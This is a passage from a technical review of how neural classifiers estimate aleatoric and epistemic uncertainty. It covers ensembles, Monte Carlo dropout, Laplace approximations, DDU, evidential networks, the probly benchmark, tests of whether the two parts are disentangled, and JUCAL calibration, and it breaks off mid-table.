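Ensemble members share one dataset, so their disagreement might miss the uncertainty that comes from training on that particular sample. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) randomly reweighted the training examples many times, trained networks with different seeds on each version, and split the mutual information into parts due to the reweighting and the seeds. The seeds contributed more in most of their tests, which helps explain why ensembles work without resampling the data. They also proved that mutual information halves when the amount of data doubles, provided the dataset is large and the model can represent the truth. If every scan from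 one machine has the wrong label, however, all the members learn the same mistake, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

Sharing parts of the network among ensemble members reduces computation but can also remove their disagreement. In a subensemble, ten separately trained output layers share one underlying network. When Hofman and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, its epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.50 for telling familiar images from OOD ones, which is no better than chance. A full ensemble reached 0.90 on OOD images similar to the training classes and 0.93 on dissimilar ones.

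### Varying a single trained network

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations, the intermediate values inside a network, to zero during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, so each pass zeroes different activations and gives a slightly different prediction. The entropy split treats these predictions as if they came from separate models.

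Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training if the network already uses dropout, but it runs the network many times on each input. Hofman and colleagues made 100 passes per input, ten times as many as for their ensemble. If dropout acts only near the output, the earlier layers need to run only once per input. The method assumes that copies of the network with different units randomly dropped resemble a sample from the posterior. How much the copies differ depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

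A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps all layers but the last fixed. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying the features, which are the outputs of the layer before it, by a set of weights. Training finds the weights that fit best, and the approximation places a bell curve around them. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, and wide where it would hardly matter. With two classes, the variance of the logit for an input with features $z$ is

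$$\operatorname{Var} = z^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1} z$$

The sum runs over the training examples, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and 100 training examples have a first feature of 1, a second feature of 0 and a predicted probability of 0.5. A new input with the same features has a variance of $1/(1+25)$, about 0.04. A new input with a first feature of 0 and a second feature of 1 has a variance of 1, because no training example constrained the second feature's weight.

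Fitting the curve takes one extra pass through the training data, and at run time only the last layer's weights need resampling. The approximation assumes that a bell curve describes the plausible weights well and that the fixed features capture whatever makes an input unusual. If the features miss it, an unfamiliar input can have familiar features and so get a low uncertainty.

### Measuring distance from the training data

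Distance and density methods compare the features of a new input directly with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance from the centre of class $c$ is

$$d_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the features usually spread and how they vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, a deviation of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The smallest distance to any class centre serves as the warning score.

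Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) gives each class its own covariance matrix and adds constraints on the network.

1. Train one network with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward alongside its output, and with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs.
2. Run all training examples through the network and record their feature vectors.
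3. For each class, compute the mean $\mu_c$, the covariance $\Sigma_c$ and the share $\pi_c$ of the training examples.
4. For a new input with features $z$, compute the density $q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve fitted to the class. The epistemic score is $-\log q(z)$.
5. If the density is high enough for the input to count as familiar, use the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric score.

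DDU trains one network and needs one pass per input, plus a density calculation that is not negligible when there are many classes. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so one covariance matrix has 4.2 million entries. DDU uses a separate matrix for each class, which makes 4.2 billion entries for a thousand classes, whereas the Mahalanobis score can use one matrix for all classes.

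Both methods assume that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cluster and that the features preserve the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A network that keeps only what helps it separate cars from trucks may place a dog in the middle of the truck cluster. The constraints in step 1 are meant to prevent this. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each class's features towards their centre, made OOD detection worse. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that uses several scales performed best in the paper's comparison.

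### Evidence in a single pass

Evidential networks output a second-order distribution directly. For each of the $K$ classes, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$. Adding one to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probability and the usual epistemic score, called vacuity, are

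$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of one third and the vacuity is 1. With nine units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still one third, but the vacuity falls to 3/30, or 0.1. With 27 units for the first class and none for the others, the first class gets 93% and the vacuity is also 0.1. A single pass can therefore distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence.

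This makes the method attractive for small devices. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, give the example of sensors that must react in real time and cannot run several networks, or one network several times. It is still unclear whether training on ordinary labels makes the amount of evidence meaningful.

### The dispute over the training loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a loss on labels does not teach a classifier a second-order distribution (a distribution over class-probability vectors) that faithfully represents its epistemic uncertainty. Labels are random draws from the class probabilities, so a model can learn those probabilities from enough labels. To learn a second-order distribution the same way, it would need a sample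 of different probability vectors drawn from that distribution. No such sample can exist, because each input has only one true probability vector.

The trouble shows in the usual evidential loss, the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution. Hayta and colleagues write it as

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \bar p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{S+1}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The number of training examples appears nowhere. For any given prediction other than complete certainty, more evidence lowers the second term. With a 50/50 prediction it is 0.17 when $S$ is 2 and 0.005 when $S$ is 100. Minimising the loss therefore drives the evidence towards infinity and the epistemic uncertainty towards zero, whether the network has learned from ten coin tosses or a million.

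Developers counter this with a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet distribution back towards a flat one. Bengs and colleagues require epistemic uncertainty to shrink on average as data accumulate and to vanish with unlimited data. They prove that too weak a penalty violates the first requirement and too strong a penalty violates the second. They acknowledge that their bounds do not rule out an intermediate strength that satisfies both.

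They also simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best-fitting second-order distribution on a scale from 0 to 9.97. After ten tosses, the spread was 0 without a penalty, 7.4 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 9.96 with a weight of 10. With a sizeable penalty, the spread fell as the number of tosses grew, but its level still depended on the chosen weight. A weight of 0.1 after 1,000 tosses gave the same spread, 4.87, as a weight of 10 after 100,000.

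The original evidential penalty differs slightly from the one in these proofs because it acts only on evidence for the wrong classes, but it has the same problem. For a fair coin with unlimited tosses and a penalty weight of 1, the loss is lowest when each side has about 0.12 units of evidence, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. With a weight of 0.01, the best amount is about 24 units and the vacuity is 0.04. Nothing remains to be learned about the coin in either case. Hofman and colleagues used these weights for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

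Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare evidential networks with a reference computed in a simulation. They draw many training sets of the same size, train an ordinary network on each, and measure how much the predictions for an input vary. An evidential network trained on one of these sets should report about the same spread.

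They prove that it generally will not. If the loss depends only on the averaged prediction, many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well. For example, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50/50, but the first represents ignorance about the class probabilities and the second near certainty about them. If the loss averages the error over the distribution, as in the formula above, one solution puts all the probability on a single point. Adding a penalty removes these solutions, but the total epistemic uncertainty across the training examples, called the "uncertainty budget", then depends on the penalty weight.

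Their simulation had one input feature, two classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples. Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave spreads close to zero. Adding a penalty widened the spreads, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no training data. The other loss gave widely different Dirichlet parameters across 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples. As Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge, the reference depends on the architecture and the training procedure, so it is not a final truth about epistemic uncertainty, but it does provide a definite target for the evidential number.

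Those who use evidential networks mostly accept the proofs but dispute how much they matter. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models users' clicks, treats the method as a heuristic. It argues that penalizing overly narrow distributions and stopping training early can give a useful proxy in practice. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, reinterpret the output. An evidential network has a single set of weights, so its output cannot measure uncertainty about them. They instead treat the evidence as a count of imaginary observations for the input, and vacuity as a measure of uncertainty about that input's class probabilities. They accept that vacuity need not vanish with unlimited data.

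A warning score only has to rank inputs well, even if it gets the amount of uncertainty wrong. Jürgens and colleagues concede this and suggest that it probably explains why evidential networks do well at OOD detection. According to Hayta and colleagues, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) similarly concluded that the networks can detect OOD inputs well even though their output should not count as Bayesian uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of a warning score, but it gives up the claim that the number measures how much the model has left to learn. The choice of method then depends on how well the ranking works in tests.

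Hayta and colleagues also weaken the case for a special loss. They show that an ordinary softmax classifier is a simplified evidential network in which the parameter for each class is $e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the class's logit. These parameters add up to $S = 156$ for logits of 5 and 2, and to 0.02 for logits of −4 and −7, although both pairs give the first class a probability of 95%. Ordinary training does not determine this total, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. On a dataset of spoken commands, simpler losses that used only the predicted probabilities, including the softmax version, did about as well as the original evidential loss in accuracy and selective prediction.

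### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods with a single ordinary network. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 more rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights, so they may have disagreed less than networks trained from scratch.

In the selective prediction test, the classifier rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. For OOD detection, the score is the AUROC of the epistemic uncertainty. The near-OOD images came from SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet, and from NINCO, a hand-checked collection with no ImageNet classes. The far-OOD images came from Textures, which contains images of surfaces, and iNaturalist, which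 contains images of plants and animals.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
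| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

In selective prediction, only six of the 23 methods beat the single network. The deep ensemble did best, but its average accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than the single network's. Part of that gain may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because the score depends on both.

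The single network did clearly worse on far-OOD images. It ranked about 22 of every 100 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images incorrectly, compared with 17 for the best method. Temperature scaling closed about half of this gap, although it doesn't represent epistemic uncertainty. The labels "near" and "far" are also a poor guide to difficulty. Of the near-OOD sets, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-hard but 0.85 on NINCO, which was higher than on either far-OOD set.

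Of the improvements in the table, the credal wrapper requires the least extra work for anyone who already has an ensemble, because it uses the same ten networks. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and considers all the predictions that fit within these limits. The epistemic score is the highest entropy among these predictions minus the lowest. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's tests with random forests, the same kind of difference worked poorly for deciding when to abstain, so its value seems to depend on the task.

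Evidential networks did worse than the single network on all three tests. Posterior networks, which derive the evidence from the density of the features, did worse still. On CIFAR-10, where Hofman and colleagues trained a smaller network, the evidential networks again had a lower far-OOD AUROC than the single network (0.890 against 0.912). These results count against the defence that the ranking works even if the amounts are wrong. They may not hold for every later variant, since Liu and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to design choices.

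DDU did much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.899 on near-OOD images and 0.935 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.901 and 0.928 for the deep ensemble. On ImageNet, it scored far below the single network on near-OOD images. One possible reason is that ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix of 2,048 features for each class.

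The choice of measure also affected OOD detection. Replacing the entropy split with the squared-error (variance) split described earlier lowered the ensemble's AUROC on NINCO from 0.85 to 0.79 with the same networks. It hardly changed selective prediction. Sale and colleagues found the two measures about equal in their OOD tests, but the drop on NINCO shows that their finding does not hold for every dataset.

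In active learning, the third task, the classifier starts with a small labelled set, and the method chooses more examples to label in each round. The score is the test accuracy averaged over all rounds. Hofman and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one of handwritten letters and one synthetic. For comparison, they trained a single network on examples chosen at random or by margin, meaning those with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

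| Strategy | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| DDU, epistemic | 0.943 | 0.693 | 0.814 |
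| Evidential network | 0.177 | 0.606 | 0.622 |

Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in most comparisons, and much better on the synthetic data. On that data, every ensemble, Bayesian, evidential, credal and density method did worse than a single network that chose examples at random. These results conflict with the usual argument that epistemic uncertainty shows where new labels will help, and with the earlier evidence for choosing data by mutual information. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 came mainly from its better predictions, since an ensemble with randomly chosen examples matched a single network that chose them by margin.

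The paper gives two labelling budgets for the synthetic data, 1,000 examples per round in the main text and 100 in the appendix, so that result is hard to interpret precisely. More generally, good scores on these tasks do not show that the aleatoric and epistemic numbers measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues examined that question in their 2024 disentanglement benchmark.

### Spending a fixed computing budget

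Hofman and colleagues gave every method the same base architecture but did not equalize computing time. Their ImageNet ensembles took about eight times as long to train as a single network. A developer with those resources could instead train one larger network or collect more data, but the benchmark does not test these alternatives. The choice of method therefore depends on which failures matter and whether training time or run time is scarce.

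The single network is the natural choice for catching wrong answers on familiar kinds of input, because it needs no extra computation and an ensemble improved on it only slightly. If OOD inputs also matter, temperature scaling can be added with little computation, but it lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet, so it needs checking on both tasks.

An ensemble makes more sense when unfamiliar inputs are the main danger and the system can run several passes per answer. Hofman and colleagues recommend it to anyone who needs one method for all three tasks. Adding the credal wrapper can improve OOD detection without further training. Ensembles of very large networks may need a separate check, because their members can agree even on unfamiliar inputs.

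When there is time to train only one network and each answer must come from a single pass, Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU. The ImageNet results suggest caution with DDU when there are many classes with few examples each. A Mahalanobis score with one shared covariance matrix needs less data and memory than DDU. A developer can add this score, or a last-layer Laplace approximation, to a network already in use. On ImageNet, the benchmark's Laplace entry matched the ensemble at OOD detection with only one trained network, but it did worse than the plain network at selective prediction. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the plain network at OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues do not specify whether this entry applied the approximation only to the last layer.

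Monte Carlo dropout suits a network that already contains dropout and a system with time to spare for each answer. But on ImageNet, 100 passes gave no clear gain over one ordinary pass, and even ten passes would take as much computation at run time as a ten-member ensemble. Evidential networks are an option when the hardware allows only one pass. A developer who chooses them should try several penalty weights and compare the results with softmax confidence on held-out data, and should not treat vacuity as a measure of missing knowledge.

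## Checking that the two numbers measure different things

The split can help a user decide what to do only if each number responds to its own kind of uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes two pictures that a classifier cannot identify. One shows an unfamiliar object in plain view, which a person may be able to name, so the epistemic number should be high. In the other, something hides the object completely, so the aleatoric number should be high and only a new picture would help. If both numbers rise for both pictures, the user cannot tell whether to ask a person or take a new picture.

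Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, set four conditions for a valid split, and de Jong and colleagues use nearly the same ones:

1. The aleatoric number follows the true aleatoric uncertainty.
2. The epistemic number follows the true epistemic uncertainty.
3. The aleatoric number does not follow the true epistemic uncertainty.
4. The epistemic number does not follow the true aleatoric uncertainty.

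Many evaluations check only the first two. De Jong and colleagues point out that total uncertainty passes both, because it rises with either kind of uncertainty. A developer could report total uncertainty under two names and still pass.

### Stand-ins for the true uncertainties

Nobody can observe the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty of a photograph, so every test relies on a substitute.

The quickest test is to compute the rank correlation between the two numbers over all test inputs, which requires no outside information. The correlation is 1 when both numbers put the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. If it is near 1, the second number adds almost nothing to the ranking. A high correlation can also occur when the split works, because the two true uncertainties may be correlated. For example, if blurred pictures are also rare in the training set, a perfect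 split would give them high values for both. A low correlation does not prove that the split works, since replacing one of the numbers with random values would also produce a low correlation.

Researchers usually use disagreement among human annotators as a substitute for aleatoric uncertainty. Two datasets, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL, provide several people's labels for each test image. The entropy of those labels is the reference, and a good aleatoric number should rank the images in a similar order. But people also disagree when they do not know the subject. A breeder may easily tell apart two breeds of dog when other people can only guess, and better-informed annotators would remove that disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues add that annotators often agree completely, which leaves many ties in the ranking, and that the exact amount of disagreement is noisy. When they tested only whether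 a score could separate images with some disagreement from images with none, the methods ranked differently on ImageNet.

The ideal reference for epistemic uncertainty would be how much a network's predictions vary across many training sets. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this impractical to compute and instead use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tests whether the epistemic number is higher for unfamiliar images. Corrupted photographs often serve as the unfamiliar images, but corruption can change both kinds of uncertainty. Blur makes a photograph unlike the training images and also removes detail, so a higher aleatoric number may be correct. Low uncertainty can also be correct for an image that differs only slightly from the training data.

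Testing the split by adding training data is closer to the textbook definition, since more data should lower the epistemic number and leave the aleatoric number unchanged. This test requires retraining the network several times, and it usually compares averages over a whole dataset. Those averages can change as expected even if the split is wrong for individual inputs.

### The first large test

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential networks and the Mahalanobis distance. Twelve are distributional, meaning they produce a second-order distribution that a formula can split. For ImageNet, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it with each method for 50 more passes through the data and repeated the best settings with five random seeds. They left one method out of the ImageNet tests because it was too unstable. For CIFAR-10,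 they trained a different network from scratch.

On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy split was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve distributional methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The Bregman decomposition, which has a separate term for bias, gave similarly high correlations. Corrupted images should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, but testing on them lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

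Some of this correlation is legitimate. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous training images than clear ones, so a network also learns less about them. To estimate how much this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced each method's aleatoric number with the annotators' disagreement, kept the epistemic number from the Bregman decomposition, and computed the correlation again. The highest correlation was 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, the latter for a method whose own two numbers had a correlation above 0.99. They concluded that at most 0.45 was inevitable on ImageNet and attributed the rest to the formulas.

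The figure of 0.45 is less reliable than it looks, because noise and ties in the annotators' labels lower any correlation with them. For almost all methods, even the best aleatoric scores reached only 0.37 to 0.46 against the same labels. An epistemic number that reaches 0.45 therefore follows human disagreement about as well as scores chosen for that purpose. Either the inevitable correlation is higher than 0.45, or the epistemic numbers already reflected aleatoric uncertainty. A further test supports the second explanation. When Mucsányi and colleagues swapped the tasks, the epistemic parts predicted human disagreement notably well, and the aleatoric parts were almost always better than the epistemic parts at detecting corrupted images.

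Combining two separate methods gave the best evidence that ImageNet itself does not force a high correlation. The Mahalanobis score was the best detector of corrupted images and was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. The two scores measure different things at different places in the network, whereas the entropy split derives both parts from the same set of predictions.

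This pairing has a weakness, though, because the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on examples of the same corruptions at the same strength, level two of five. At level three, ensembles did better than the detector, and at levels four and five it did worse than the ordinary network. DDU, a similar method not tuned on such examples, was the worst detector at level two, with an AUROC of 0.675. Anyone who copies the pairing should test it on shifts that were not used to tune the detector.

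On ImageNet, evidential networks were considerably better than other methods at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. But they were also less accurate, and they lost this advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. This fits their low selective prediction score in the later *probly* benchmark.

Mucsányi and colleagues trained an evidential network on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.9993 between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, an especially poor split. A two-class example suggests why. With no evidence, the aleatoric part is 0.72 bits and the epistemic part is 0.28. Adding eight units of evidence for the first class lowers them to 0.41 and 0.06. When nearly all the evidence favours one class, the amount of evidence determines both parts, so they move together.

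The benchmark results are also a reason to test the split on one's own data. On nine of thirteen tasks, the correlation between how methods ranked on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5. For agreement with human annotators, the correlation was only 0.08.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Doubts about the split predate this benchmark. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) reported that learning one kind of uncertainty interfered with learning the other, and that ensembles separated them best. De Jong and colleagues agree that there is a problem, but they don't accept correlation between the two numbers as proof of it, because accurate estimates must correlate whenever the true uncertainties do.

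Their alternative is a pair of experiments. In the first, they train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the second, they shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The loss of accuracy in each experiment serves as the measure of how much uncertainty they added. They then combine four correlations into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

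$$\text{UDE} = \tfrac14\Big(|\rho_{a,\text{noise}}-1| + |\rho_{e,\text{size}}-1| + |\rho_{a,\text{size}}| + |\rho_{e,\text{noise}}|\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{a,\text{noise}}$ is the correlation between the aleatoric number and the loss of accuracy in the label-noise experiment, and the other terms are defined the same way. A perfect split scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both numbers would make all four correlations about 1 and score 0.5, which is a useful baseline for the results.

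On four small datasets (two of images, one of wines and one of brain signals), the entropy split had an average error between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers generated the plausible models. This is only a little better than reporting total uncertainty twice. A rival split, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty as a variance in the logits, had average errors between 0.51 and 0.73. Flipout, a method that adds random noise to the weights, gave the lowest average error. Valdenegro-Toro had found that Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

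The entropy split did better with an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, where the error was 0.25. The epistemic number correlated at 0.97 with the loss of accuracy from smaller training sets and at only 0.015 with the loss from label noise. The aleatoric number followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also correlated at 0.95 with the loss from smaller training sets. So the epistemic number met both of its conditions, but the aleatoric number failed the third. This is the most encouraging result so far for a warning based on epistemic uncertainty.

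Correlation is a limited check because it measures how steadily two quantities change together and ignores the size of the change, so a tiny but regular drift can look like complete failure. The correlation can also be near zero when a number first rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic number did fall when the researchers shuffled all the labels, so the whole curve is worth plotting. De Jong and colleagues also acknowledge that a split that works on average may not be correct for each input.

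Starting from pretrained weights changed the result. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. The epistemic number became very small, and the two correlations that should have been near zero were both above 0.9. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of what Mucsányi and colleagues saw on ImageNet. It cannot explain all of it, because the CIFAR-10 networks in their benchmark started from scratch and had even higher correlations. The good ImageNet result does not apply to networks that start from pretrained weights, which many developers use.

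Studies disagree on whether the aleatoric number rises or falls as training data grow. Mucsányi and colleagues found that it fell for most methods on CIFAR-10, and Wimmer and colleagues saw it fall in most of their earlier tests. De Jong and colleagues found that it rose on CIFAR-10, possibly because they trained on small samples for proportionally more passes, which can make a network memorise its examples and become overconfident. In all these studies, the aleatoric number depended partly on how much the network had learned.

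### Calibrating the two parts

Ordinary temperature scaling can make an ensemble more or less confident overall, but it cannot correct an ensemble that overstates one kind of uncertainty and understates the other. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead of one. With $f_m$ as the logits of model $m$ and $\bar f$ as their average over the $M$ models, the new prediction is

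$$\bar p = \frac1M\sum_m \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature and mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. Values of $c_2$ above 1 increase the disagreement between models, and values below 1 reduce it. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that assigns the highest likelihood to the correct labels of a held-out set.

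Suppose an ensemble of two models classifies inputs into two classes. For one input, both models put the first class's logit 2 above the second's, and their average probability for the first class is 88%. For another input, the differences are 3 and 1, and the average is 84%. With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 2$, the first average rises to 92% and the second falls to 75%. A single temperature would have moved both in the same direction.

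Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on image classifiers and on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error, by up to 15%. A prediction can also list several classes so that it includes the right one with a chosen frequency, usually 99%, and JUCAL shortened these lists by up to 20%. On most of the text datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than fifty with ordinary temperature scaling. Some of the gain does not require the second constant, since applying a temperature to each model before averaging also shortened the lists significantly.

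The training-data test matters more here than better predictions, which do not prove that the two parts are separate. The epistemic part was lower with the full data than with a tenth of it on all six text tasks for ensembles of fifty, and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric part rose on some tasks and fell on others. A valid split should show this pattern, which contrasts with the falling aleatoric numbers in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mucsányi and colleagues. But the test compares amounts of data, not calibrated and uncalibrated ensembles, so it does not show that the two constants caused the separation. Heiss and colleagues call their own experiments on this point far too limited. They also note that no method can adjust either part in isolation. For example, when total uncertainty is at its maximum, raising one part must lower the other.

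### Checking the amounts against labels

Ordinary calibration cannot validate the split. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example about X-rays. A model gives many scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One label per scan cannot distinguish these cases, because half the labels are positive in both. Labels from two independent doctors can, because the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

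Disagreement between independent labels gives a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For an input with true class probabilities $p_k$, two independent labels differ with probability $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, which is the aleatoric part of the variance split. If two doctors disagree on 20 of 100 scans for which the classifier predicts 50%, the average aleatoric uncertainty is about 0.20. Total uncertainty for a 50% prediction is 0.50, so the epistemic part is about 0.30.

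Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture of probabilities matches the true mixture among all inputs that get the same prediction. They prove that such a model's aleatoric number is correct on average over those inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. Unlike the usual Bayesian guarantees, this one doesn't assume that the network can represent the truth. It covers only inputs like those used to check calibration, and the check needs independent labels for the same input. A hospital can get these by asking two doctors to read one scan, but not when the label is whether a patient recovers, because that can be observed only once.

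A more recent test needs only one label per input. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines epistemic calibration for problems with two classes. Among inputs that get the same set of predictions from the ensemble members, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency of the positive class. For example, if two members predict 90% and 50%, the variance is 0.04. If 70% of these inputs are positive, the average squared distance is also 0.04 and the model passes. If only 50% are positive, the average squared distance is 0.08, and the error is the difference, 0.04. The Expected Epistemic Calibration Error averages such differences over groups of inputs with similar predictions.

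Hoarau compared methods on ten tasks made from CIFAR-10, each separating one class from the other nine. Among the methods that suit this definition, random forests had the largest error. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which randomly removes connections instead of activations, did well. In a simulation, a random forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than fifty. The test needs a lot of labelled data because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of ensemble members. For an ensemble in the simulation, about 200 groups and 10,000 test cases gave a good estimate.

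Passing this test shows less about the split than its name suggests. The error in the example, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the average prediction of 70% and the observed 50%. The test therefore checks whether the average prediction is right within each group, which is stricter than ordinary calibration but does not show that disagreement comes from missing knowledge. Several identical copies of one well-calibrated network would pass with an epistemic uncertainty of zero everywhere. Hoarau also proves that if a model passes perfectly, its variance gives no information about the label beyond what the average prediction gives. Such a model's epistemic number would add nothing to its softmax confidence for catching errors on familiar data.

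### A procedure for a developer's own classifier

A developer can combine these tests into a check that takes a few training runs. The check should use the same architecture, starting weights and ensemble size as the classifier that will be deployed.

1. Compute both numbers for every input in a clean test set, and record their averages and their rank correlation.
2. Retrain on 10%, 25% and 50% of the training data, keeping the classes in proportion. Choose the length of training by the loss on held-out data each time, so that the networks neither underfit nor memorise.
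3. Retrain on all the data with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels replaced at random. Use the same clean test set.
4. Collect two independent labels for about 300 test inputs. Sort the inputs into three groups by the aleatoric part of the variance split, and compare each group's average with the share of inputs on which the two labels differ.
5. Compare the epistemic number with total uncertainty and softmax confidence at the job the warning is for, on data that played no part in tuning.

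The results of steps 2 and 3 are easier to interpret as percentage changes than as correlations. For label noise, *Not Just How Much, But Where* divides the percentage rise in the epistemic number by the percentage rise in the aleatoric number. A ratio of 0 means perfect separation, 1 means none, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. If the aleatoric number doubles while the epistemic number rises by 20%, the ratio is 0.2. A small rise in the epistemic number is not a fault, because noisy labels carry less information and so leave the model with more to learn, as Heiss and colleagues also point out.

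For step 2, the ratio is inverted, so the aleatoric number's percentage drop is divided by the epistemic number's. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mucsányi and colleagues, going from 10% to 100% of the data lowered a deep ensemble's aleatoric number by 64%, from 0.235 to 0.084, and its epistemic number by 77%, from 0.161 to 0.037. The ratio is 0.83, which means the aleatoric number mostly reflected the same lack of data.

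| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Each number reacts mainly to its own experiment | The split works on average for this kind of data |
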